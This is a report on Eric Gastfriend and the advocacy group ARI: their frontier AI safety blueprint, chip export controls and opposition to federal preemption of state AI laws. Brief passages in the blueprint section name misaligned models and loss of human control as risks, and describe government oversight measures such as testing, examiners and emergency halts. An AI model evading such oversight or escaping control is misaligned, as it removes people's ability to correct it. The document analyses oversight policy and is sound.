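# Eric Gastfriend and Americans for Responsible Innovation: Their Advocacy on AI Policy

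## Who is Eric Gastfriend, and what has he said about AI?

Eric Gastfriend is a technology entrepreneur who became an AI policy advocate. In late 2023 he and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Pentagon official, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. that presses Congress and federal agencies for rules on AI. In August 2026, ARI's *Team* page still listed Carson as president and Gastfriend as executive director.

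Much of ARI's work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few well-funded developers build. ARI has also campaigned against preemption of state AI laws, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It is also interested in export controls, which are government limits on selling or supplying sensitive technology abroad and for AI mostly cover advanced chips. The Trump administration has kept strict controls on chips bound for China while avoiding the blanket bans of the Biden years, according to an article that Senator Banks's office (2026) carried in June.

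Carson speaks for ARI much more often than Gastfriend does. There are fairly few sources for Gastfriend's own views: a 2015 paper, a launch letter he signed with Carson, a statement on a Senate report, and some remarks in press releases. His earlier career offers some further evidence.

### Happy Cloud and DynamiCare

Gastfriend graduated from Brown University in 2010 with a degree in international relations, then spent three years as general manager of Happy Cloud, a cloud gaming start-up, according to *Eric Gastfriend*, a Future of Life Institute biography from his student days. He oversaw software and business development there, and the company licensed its technology to large game publishers such as Warner Bros., according to Karaoglu (2019) in *Today's Entrepreneur*. He earned an MBA from Harvard Business School in 2015. He also studied AI and machine learning there, according to VentureFizz's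 *Episode 293*, the page for a podcast about his next company. His published biographies list no other formal training in AI.

That company was DynamiCare Health, which he co-founded in 2016 and ran as chief executive. It sells an app for people trying to stop using drugs, alcohol or tobacco. The app uses contingency management, a treatment that pays patients small sums for behaviour that doctors can verify, above all abstinence. Patients take breath or saliva tests at home, at random times, on camera. If a test is negative, money goes onto a debit card that does not work in bars or liquor stores and cannot be used to withdraw cash. According to the National Council (2022), a membership body for addiction and mental health clinics, more than 100 randomised trials over 50 years support the approach, which can double abstinence rates compared with usual care. Gastfriend told Karaoglu that he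 started the company after learning that effective treatments for the opioid epidemic existed but were going unused.

Part of the reason was legal. The federal Anti-Kickback Statute forbids payments meant to induce business that federal health programmes pay for, and a clinic that pays its patients can appear to be doing that. Many providers believed that paying a patient more than $75 a year might break the law, and one federal health agency imposed that limit on its grantees, although specialists considered such sums too small to work. DynamiCare asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services for an opinion on its programme, which paid up to $599. In March 2022 the National Council announced that the inspector general had concluded the programme would not put the company at risk of sanctions. DynamiCare had tied 70% of the money to negative test results and logged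 every payment so that an auditor could trace it.

Gastfriend said at the time that contingency management "is not a kickback – it's a foundation for treatment." He added that the opinion dispelled the myth that federal rules *always* prohibit the method. One favourable opinion is enough to refute "always", but it didn't protect other providers, because such opinions cover only the company that requests them, and only if that company has described its programme accurately. This is an early case of Gastfriend working with a regulator. His company built verification into the product, asked for a ruling in advance, and received permission to pay about eight times what many clinics thought the law allowed.

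A new chief executive took over DynamiCare in 2023, according to DynamiCare Health's *Our Leadership*. Gastfriend and Carson founded ARI the same year. Gastfriend kept a seat on DynamiCare's board, according to his official ARI biography, *Eric Gastfriend*.

### Effective altruism at Harvard

Gastfriend was also active in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its concerns range from the suffering of farmed chickens to human extinction by AI. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* described students who have devoted their careers to preventing such an extinction. At Harvard, Gastfriend co-founded a university-wide group for graduate students, and in the summer of 2015 he started the Philanthropy Advisory Fellowship within it. In the fellowship, small teams of graduate students advised donors for free on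 where their money would do the most good.

In *PAF off to a good start* (2016), Gastfriend reported that the fellowship had eight fellows and three clients in its first semester, then 27 applications and 15 fellows in its second. None of the projects he described concerned AI. One team helped a large corporation design a giving programme, and another worked out how a donor might fund research on gene drives, a genetic technique that could eliminate diseases such as malaria. The second group of fellows studied African mental health, Indian schooling, sanitation in poor countries and American civic technology. Gastfriend planned to measure how many recommendations clients followed and how much money the fellowship influenced.

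His comments on the movement's online forum dealt mostly with mental health and drug policy. In one, he argued against widening access to opioid painkillers in poor countries. He wrote that the United States had failed to manage prescription opioids even though its regulation was decades ahead of most of theirs, so it would be better to help those governments monitor misuse first. In another, he discussed the hypothesis that many people lack trace amounts of lithium. If research supported it, he wanted the Food and Drug Administration to recommend a daily intake, so that manufacturers could add lithium to labelled foods and people could choose whether to eat them. He thought adding it to the water supply was ethically problematic and unnecessary. In both comments he paid close attention to what a regulator could realistically do.

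### The 2015 paper on the growth of science

Gastfriend's best-known piece from this period is *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published it on 5 November 2015 and lists it among its most popular posts in *Our content*. The title is a claim that Derek de Solla Price, the founder of the quantitative study of science, made in 1961. Price also thought that the growth of science was about to level off. Gastfriend set out to check whether the statistic still held and whether growth had levelled off.

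He used three measures: doctorates awarded, patents granted and papers published.

| Measure | Coverage | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorates per year | US, UK, Australia, India, China | about 18 years since 1961 |
| Patents per year | Worldwide, or the major patent offices | about 19 years since 1961 |
| Papers per year | Worldwide, from an earlier study by Bornmann and Mutz | about 9 years in the later 20th century |

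The number of American doctorates levelled off after 1971, but growth in China made up for this from the 1980s. To estimate the share of scientists still alive, Gastfriend assumed that each earned a doctorate at 27 and died at 80. He therefore counted everyone who graduated from 1959 onwards as living, and they made up 90% of the total since 1900.

Steady doubling produces this result almost automatically. If the number of new scientists doubles every *T* years and each lives *L* years after graduating, the share still alive is 1 − 2^(−*L*/*T*). With *L* at 53 years, a doubling time of 18 years gives about 87%, and Price's older figure of 15 years gives about 91%. The estimate is therefore fairly robust to the weak points in the data. For most countries outside the United States, the records began only in 1999, and Gastfriend extended them backwards in a straight line.

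It is harder to tell whether more scientists means more progress. Gastfriend accepted that discoveries are getting more difficult to make, but he thought that science compensates by building on itself. For example, advances in statistics and electrical engineering had made machine learning practical, and machine learning was now helping computational biology. His only figure for this effect was a loose "million-fold multiplier". Three years later, Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discussed research that calculated that the average scientist working on transistors was eighteen times less productive than fifty years earlier. That figure depends on treating a constant percentage improvement in chips as constant progress. If progress is measured by the number of transistors per chip instead, output and staff have both grown exponentially, and the decline in productivity disappears.

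He responded to the objection that standards had fallen by calculating how much a decline would matter. If two thirds of published findings were replicable in 1900 and only one third are today, he argued, that cancels one of the century's roughly seven doublings and leaves six. (He used a doubling time of 15 years for papers here, not the nine he had quoted earlier; the shorter time would have strengthened his case.) Later evidence supports him on the narrower question of volume. In *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) found that the number of papers was still rising every year and that Price's plateau had not arrived.

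Eight years before ARI, Gastfriend concluded in a paper that the growth of science had implications "both good and bad, for the future of humanity" and that people would struggle to grasp how fast technology would change. He did not discuss risks from AI or propose any policy in the paper.

### The launch of ARI

ARI went public on 6 March 2024. In their launch letter, Carson and Gastfriend (2024), in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, introduced themselves as a former member of Congress and a health technology founder, and promised to take money from individuals and not from industry. They divided their work into three areas:

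- **Current harms**, with algorithmic bias and interference in elections as the examples.
- **National security**, which covered export controls and American competitiveness.
- **Emerging risks**, meaning threats that have only begun to appear and may develop unpredictably as AI improves.

The practical proposals came out the same day in Axios' *New approach to regulating AI*. In response to the complaint that Washington does not know how to regulate AI, ARI proposed borrowing rules that already work in other dangerous or sensitive industries. A board would oversee the auditors of AI systems, like the one Congress set up to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Democracies would coordinate their supply chains through an "AI Suppliers Group," modeled on the group that nuclear exporters formed during the Cold War. Cloud companies would have to check who was renting their computers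 to train AI, much as banks check their customers. ARI also proposed a database of incidents, an idea it took from cybersecurity, and more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards.

Carson made the argument for this to Axios. He said the government regulates drugs, aircraft, banks and nuclear plants differently, but its toolkit is adaptable. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of incompetence, but it is weaker as a prediction of what Congress will do. As Axios pointed out, lawmakers had never passed comprehensive rules for software or digital platforms, the industries closest to AI. The audit proposal also has a gap, because AI auditors in 2024 had few settled standards like the ones accountants use. That is presumably one reason to fund NIST as well.

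Axios called Gastfriend "an effective altruist" and reported that he and Carson had supplied the seed funding. Effective altruists broadly believe that badly managed AI could be catastrophic, and many support controls on chip exports to China, according to *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical Washington Examiner article about a different organisation. Gastfriend was clearly active in the movement, but his work there was about charity and public health, so the label is a poor guide to his views on AI.

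### His own statements on AI

Gastfriend made his fullest statement in his own name ten weeks after the launch. On 15 May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI legislation. Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, called it an important step forward and praised its coverage of current harms, innovation, national security and emerging threats. Apart from innovation, these are ARI's own three areas. He singled out one measure, full funding of NIST's budget request for AI, which ARI had supported by co-leading a letter signed by more than 90 organisations, companies and universities. He urged Congress to turn the roadmap into legislation, saying the cost of inaction was "too high".

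Other advocates criticized the same roadmap. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called the forums that preceded it "a stalling tactic" and said that industry had dominated them behind closed doors. They argued that a long list of proposals was no substitute for enforceable law. Gastfriend also wanted law, but disagreed with them about whether the senators had brought it closer. He probably praised the roadmap because he expected ARI to get further by working with the senators than by attacking them.

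Safety and competitiveness go together in both 2024 texts, but the kind of competitiveness differs slightly. In the launch letter, Carson and Gastfriend called AI "dual-use", meaning that the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends. They wanted to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading without stifling innovation, to secure the country's competitive edge in technology. In the roadmap statement, Gastfriend warned that the window for American leadership on global AI *policy* was shrinking, which is a reason to legislate quickly even if American companies are already ahead. Neither text addresses cases where the two aims conflict, such as when a safety test delays an American model while a foreign rival ships its own.

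He is also unspecific about the gravest risks. The two texts contain no mention of biological weapons, people losing control of AI systems, or extinction, and no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is or when it might come. "Emerging risks" could cover all of these, or much milder things. He may be unspecific because a group that needs votes from both parties has little to gain from a forecast that half of Congress might find outlandish, but that is a guess. The omission does not show that Gastfriend discounts such risks.

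There appears to be no op-ed on AI under Gastfriend's name alone, and no podcast interview with him about AI policy, up to late 2026. Brad Carson, ARI's president, has done both. Rocco's *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids* announced one of his op-eds, and in the podcast episode *Brad Carson*, on Audible, he discusses both immediate harms and catastrophic risks. Gastfriend has been more concrete about present-day harms. In November 2025, he said in MacKenzie's press release *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that a federal override of state AI laws would expose children, artists and workers, among others.

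## What does ARI want the federal government to do about frontier AI and chip exports?

ARI wants the government to set binding safety standards for the few companies that build frontier AI, check that they comply, and keep the most advanced American chips out of China. Its fullest plan for AI safety is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint published in August 2026. Iskandar Haykel, ARI's acting policy director, was the principal author. The blueprint lists neither Gastfriend nor Carson as an author or contributor, so its details are best read as ARI's position rather than either man's personal view.

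### From the AI Safety Institute to the blueprint

ARI started with smaller requests. In October 2024, ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, led a coalition of more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, according to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2026). The coalition asked Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within NIST, into law. Without a statute, a later administration could have closed it. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARI commented on that administration's AI Action Plan in March 2025. In May 2026 it called for government contracts to depend on security reviews of models, a condition that would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government.

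By July 2026 ARI wanted rules for every frontier developer. In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Haykel and Bradford Kimball wrote that the administration had effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. They called this a de facto licensing scheme. They also argued that no law required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers had weakened or worked around its own commitments over the previous two years. Any federal law, in their view, should therefore include:

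- standards that developers do not write alone
- mandatory rules, with a government body that sets and enforces them
- testing before a model reaches the public, and afterwards
- a clear procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model
- independent assurance, meaning that someone other than the developer checks its safety practices

A sixth condition concerns state law. The blueprint followed within weeks and turned these conditions into a regulatory system.

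### Which developers the blueprint covers

The blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

A hypothetical company, Alder, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and spent $400 million on training last year, so it is covered. Another, Birch, spent $600 million across many models, none of which took more than 6 × 10^25 operations. Birch is exempt, even if better algorithms have made its best model as capable as Alder's.

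This is the usual objection to compute thresholds, and ARI concedes it. Its plan, a reasonable one, would require the regulator to review the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on what models can do, with technical help from CAISI. But nobody has agreed on such a definition yet, so a company like Birch could stay outside the rules for years. The spending test is easier to defend. As chips get cheaper, more universities and small firms will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and the $100 million minimum will exempt them from the rules.

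### Standards that cannot fall

Each covered developer would publish a safety framework, its account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The framework has to address five kinds of risk:

1. chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
2. offensive hacking
3. automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers
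4. harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
5. autonomy, which includes misaligned models and loss of human control

For each one, the developer explains how it tests and why its tests are sufficient, which results require it to act, and when it will notify the government. It also names an officer responsible for the framework.

Several states already require published frameworks, and ARI would add a federal minimum for what they contain. The regulator would update the minimum periodically, using developers' practices, CAISI's analysis and independent research. It could add new kinds of risk but not remove any of the five, and no update could lower the margin of safety that the previous one set. A developer could still switch to a less demanding technique if advances in safety research made it equally protective.

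Because the floor can only rise, if an early regulator demands far more than a risk warrants, later regulators cannot correct the mistake without help from Congress. The blueprint partly addresses this problem: the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office would review each part first.

### Who checks the developers

ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether that framework meets the federal minimum. A company that promises very little and keeps its promise would pass on compliance but fail on adequacy. Private verifiers could eventually take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself.

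The handover would happen in three phases, separately for each kind of risk:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. The government and one accredited private verifier, which the developer chooses, both examine the developer.
3. Two private verifiers examine the developer. It chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Even in the third phase, federal examiners would do some of the work to keep their skills. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could earn more than a set percentage of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would have some protection from lawsuits while the government was also examining the same risks, but would lose it once the public relied mainly on their work.

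There is good reason to begin with the government, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. But Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted a problem with a similar proposal from OpenAI: a federal review requirement can be enforced only as far as CAISI has the staff to carry it out. ARI expects federal examiners to lack time, not competence, and would bring in private verifiers to relieve them. In the second phase, however, the government would still examine everything and would also have to supervise the verifiers. Its workload would fall only in the third phase, which ARI admits may never arrive. Limited government capacity is probably the plan's most serious weakness, and fixing it would require money and hiring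 powers that Congress would have to grant.

Cost is a smaller problem. *The Frontier Scenario*, by ARI's Morgan Plummer, describes a fictional year at a covered company, with 10 to 12 federal examiners working permanently inside each developer, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. If each examiner costs $400,000 a year, the team costs less than $5 million, or under 5% of what the smallest covered developer spends on training. Delay might cost more, especially when a company's rivals are about to release their own models. In the scenario, the company gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, government specialists have 30 days to test it, and the model needs another evaluation before public release.

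Developers would also report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research, an idea ARI borrowed from public companies' financial reports. The reports would give the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the output that a human checks. Developers would have four business days to report a major change. ARI singles out automated research because it could speed up every other danger until the standards can no longer keep pace, and because companies hold the evidence about it and have reasons to keep it private. Most of each report would stay confidential, but the government would publish an annual summary across all developers.

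### Halting a dangerous model

The most contentious power in the blueprint is the emergency order, which lets a senior official stop a company from developing, using or releasing a model. An official might issue one if examiners found that a model was helping people attack power grids. The order takes effect immediately but lapses if the government doesn't petition a court within 72 hours. If the government does petition, the order stays in force while the court considers the case on an expedited schedule, but lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court needs substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. The losing side can appeal.

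Critics of such a power worry that an administration could use it against companies it dislikes. The 72-hour limit addresses much of this concern, because the government has to go to court quickly and prove its case. But the limit doesn't apply to ordinary disputes over safeguards. Each framework must include conditions for stopping work on a model, and if the regulator and the developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants work to halt until they resolve the dispute. In ARI's fictional example this takes a few weeks, but a hostile regulator could make it last much longer. A law based on the blueprint would need a deadline for these halts too.

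### ARI's objections to the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July, has many of the same parts as the blueprint. The two differ mainly in how much they rely on private verifiers and how long they let the government act without a judge.

| | ARI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
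| Who examines adequacy | Government examiners | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest developers |
| Lawsuits against verifiers | Protection shrinks as the public relies more on their work | Immunity for catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct |
| Emergency halts | Government must go to court within 72 hours | Provisional order for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Court review | Government must show substantial evidence | Developer can sue once the order is final; the court overturns it only if it is arbitrary or unlawful |
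| Compute threshold | Regulator adjusts it | Regulator can only raise it |

Supporters of the bill think a market can build expertise that the government lacks. Fathom welcomed the bill as the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification, and it wants verifiers to compete. ARI was more critical, and in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* it made two objections apart from the bill's treatment of state laws.

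First, it said that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue for reporting violations. This is nearly right. The House bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as a stolen model or a loss of control. But a company can ignore its own framework without having such an incident, and the bill does not protect employees from retaliation for reporting.

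Second, Carson objected that developers would decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a developer has an interest in estimating the benefits generously. Private verifiers would review the largest developers at least every six months, but they would not have to approve a model before its release. Carson credited the bill with letting the government halt a model after release. His objection is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall them once people have copied them.

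LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### The case for keeping advanced chips from China

ARI has supported export controls since its launch. In MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports*, from April 2025, Carson argued that China's main bottleneck in AI is access to advanced chips and that the United States should keep that bottleneck in place. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay just within the export limits of the time. It is particularly good at inference, the work of running a trained model, and Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth.

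In a letter to the Commerce Department (2025), ARI cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had made significant advances with fewer resources, as a sign of what China could do with more chips. The example can also be used to argue against chip restrictions, since scarcity did not stop DeepSeek. Days after the letter, the department said it would require licences for the H20, a decision ARI praised in MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*.

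The administration reversed itself that summer. On 28 July 2025 ARI published a letter of protest from Carson and 19 others, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 outperforms the restricted H100 at inference, that making it uses up scarce factory capacity, that China's army would benefit, and that the reversal would make other controls look negotiable. They asked the department to keep blocking advanced AI chips in general, which would also cover later chips better than the H20.

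In October 2025 ARI sent the administration a memo against selling China chips from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line. The chip being considered for sale, the B30A, reportedly offers half the performance of Nvidia's best chip at half the price, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), so a buyer could match the better chip by buying two. ARI also publicised IFP's estimate that sales could cut America's lead in computing power from 31-fold to less than fourfold, or even give China the lead. The effect would depend on how many chips China bought.

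In December President Trump instead announced sales of the H200, which is weaker than Blackwell chips but much stronger than the H20. The conditions included a volume cap of 50% of sales to American customers and a 25% fee for the government, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. When the approval became formal in January 2026, Pottinger told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track", BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* reported.

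### Do the controls backfire?

The best argument against ARI's position is that bans push China to do without American chips. ITIF, a technology think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that restrictions drive Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers, who then improve faster. (Michael Brown of ITIF had signed the July letter.) There is some evidence for ITIF's argument. The Chinese developer Zhipu built its latest model with Huawei's chips and sells it far more cheaply than comparable American models, according to Brookings.

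ITIF also pointed out that China told its companies to stop buying Nvidia chips in September 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again. It concluded that the American ban had been giving Beijing what it wanted. But China's decision also suggests that it will pursue its own chips whether or not America sells to it, which complicates ITIF's argument. ARI's Chris MacKenzie drew a different lesson in *China bans tech companies from buying Nvidia AI chips*, arguing that Chinese demand is unreliable, so policy should put American developers and allies first.

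How quickly China can catch up depends on Huawei. White House officials reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a claim that the House Select Committee on China (2025) questioned. Even if the claim is true, each Huawei chip does less than a fifth as much as each Nvidia chip, because the Huawei system uses 384 chips and the Nvidia system uses 72. China can make up for that with quantity only if it can make and power enough chips. On current evidence, the controls slow China down but also give it more reason to build its own chip industry.

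Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how soon very powerful AI arrives, as the title of the Brookings article implies. A temporary lead in computing power could matter enormously if such AI is a few years away, but America may lose more by giving up the Chinese market if it is decades away.

### American buyers first, and chips that report their location

ARI's other main chip proposal was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China and other "countries of concern". Carson and Cass (2025) urged Congress to keep it in the annual defence bill. Cass leads the conservative think tank American Compass. The Senate passed the Act as part of that bill in October 2025. ARI's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* supported its claim of a chip shortage by quoting Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said "everything's sold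 out".

Nvidia has also said that H20 sales do not affect its supply of other products, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Whether chips are scarce also matters for the argument about lost revenue. If they are scarce, every chip sent to China is one an American company could have had, and Nvidia loses little by selling at home. If they are not, the ban reduces Nvidia's sales, but American buyers don't need the GAIN AI Act to get chips. Nvidia's critics and defenders each tend to cite only the part of this argument that supports their position.

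CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* added that the act would cover even the older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Lawmakers reportedly rejected the act in December after lobbying by Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*.

Controls also fail if smugglers can get around them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* described vendors openly selling restricted H100s at a market in Shenzhen, though Huang has said there is no evidence of chip diversion. Carson asked committee chairs in Congress to hold a hearing on the diversion of Nvidia chips, citing criminal charges against two Chinese nationals over illegal shipments.

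The Chip Security Act addresses the same problem and would require location checks on advanced chips within 180 days, followed by a study of further safeguards, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, warned in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that attackers could exploit the location feature. That risk depends on the design, because a chip that answers occasional queries from a server reveals much less than one that someone can control remotely.

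In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the next defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Senate Democrats pressed Trump over export controls when he met Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*). By November, many Republicans were also signalling support for tighter rules (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*), and Scissors and Wong (2026) urged lawmakers to close the remaining loopholes in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*.

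## Why does ARI defend state AI laws, and which harms does it want them to address?

ARI defends state AI laws because Congress has passed no general AI rules that could replace them. It opposes federal preemption of these laws until strong federal rules exist, and would then accept only a narrow version. The dispute is largely about whether federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor) or forbid them to go further (a ceiling). ARI wants a floor, while technology trade groups have mostly pushed for a single national standard, which in practice means a ceiling.

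### When ARI would accept preemption

The last of the six conditions that ARI set in July 2026 is that a federal law should not preempt state frontier AI laws unless it meets the other five. Even then, it could displace state rules only on the specific tasks Congress has taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk or accrediting the people who evaluate them. States would keep their full authority until the federal framework was in effect, not just passed, and courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

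The August blueprint would leave states more authority. ARI proposed "compliance equivalence", under which a developer that obeys a federal rule also satisfies a state rule, as long as the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well. For example, if a federal rule required developers to report safety incidents within three days, a report that met that deadline would also satisfy a state rule allowing 15 days, but a state could still enforce a one-day deadline.

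The two documents are only partly consistent. In July, ARI said states should be free to legislate outside three areas connected to national security: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over AI. That implies Congress could impose a ceiling in those areas. The blueprint sets a floor in every area, although its closing pages say states can raise standards "in most cases". The July conditions are probably the most ARI would concede, and the blueprint is probably what it would prefer, but a congressional negotiator could fairly ask which one ARI would settle for. The blueprint also doesn't say who decides whether two rules are equivalent. Deadlines are easy to compare, but it is much harder to compare a state's annual audit with permanent federal examiners, and companies would probably end up asking the courts.

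### The attempts of 2025

The first big fight was over a ten-year moratorium in House Republicans' 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states from passing or enforcing laws on AI models, and a Senate committee then rewrote it as a condition on federal funding, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* (2025). Obernolte defended the moratorium, saying that states could still use consumer protection laws that did not single out AI. Trahan, later his partner on the FRONTIER Act, opposed it and said Congress should not give technology companies "blanket immunity", IAPP reported. The moratorium came with almost no federal rules to replace the state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

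By November, Republicans were again trying to preempt state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. ARI publicised a letter of protest from state lawmakers and ran a website tracking the measure's opponents. ARI's press release, *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* (MacKenzie), listed 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, which makes 280 signatories rather than the 290 in its headline. They came from 43 states. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general sent a similar letter.

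Gastfriend predicted that the measure would meet "broad-based opposition" from lawmakers of both parties and from consumer groups, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*. He was correct, though a 99–1 vote had already made such opposition likely. On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill would not include preemption. Carson said the industry's "rushed attempt" had "activated a movement that clapped back", in a statement carried by MLex's *US AI policy group celebrates state AI law preemption dropping from NDAA* (2025).

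Nine days later President Trump signed an executive order on the same subject. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. This one instead told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

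The administration also pressured individual states. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that Fiefia then unseated a state senator. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its main targets, according to Just Security, were state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety or could make them liable for catastrophes.

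### The Great American AI Act

The moratorium's supporters had offered the states nothing in return, but in June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft that did, the Great American AI Act. It would have created federal transparency rules, licensed auditors, and given CAISI $100 million a year. In exchange, it would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

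Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts the week the draft came out. With Public Citizen, Encode and other groups, it gathered thousands of petitions from voters there. At an ARI press conference, the law professor Zephyr Teachout called the clause "an incredibly broad preemption regime", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed another letter, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. The leaders of House Democrats' own AI commission also rejected the draft.

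The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended it as "cooperative federalism" because state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the Justice Department. There would be one standard with many enforcers, the office said, as under the Clean Air Act. But that law also lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power plants, so the comparison better supports a federal minimum that states can exceed.

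### Why "development" and "deployment" are hard to separate

ARI's most detailed objection was to where the draft drew the line between developers, who train models, and deployers, who offer them to the public through apps or websites. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argued that deployers cannot see a model's training data or change its weights. A state law about deployment may therefore require changes that only a developer can make.

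Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, for example, is one of many state laws meant to protect children from harmful chatbots. Its text regulates the chatbots' operators, but an operator that rents its model from another company cannot retrain it, so the developer would have to make any changes to the model itself. The Great American AI Act counted training, fine-tuning and safety checks before release as development. A company could therefore argue in court that Idaho was really regulating development, and that federal law had overridden Idaho's law.

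Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought such an argument might succeed. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only Congress could regulate. He concluded that courts would probably consider a law's effect as well as its wording. He was unsure whether the draft would override Idaho's law, but thought it would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

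ARI overstated its case when it said that the "only way to comply" with many child safety laws is to train the model differently. An operator can filter a chatbot's replies, check users' ages, or refer a user in crisis to a helpline without changing the model, so parts of Idaho's law might survive. Still, a state would have to win that argument in court for each law, and even a failed lawsuit can delay a law for years.

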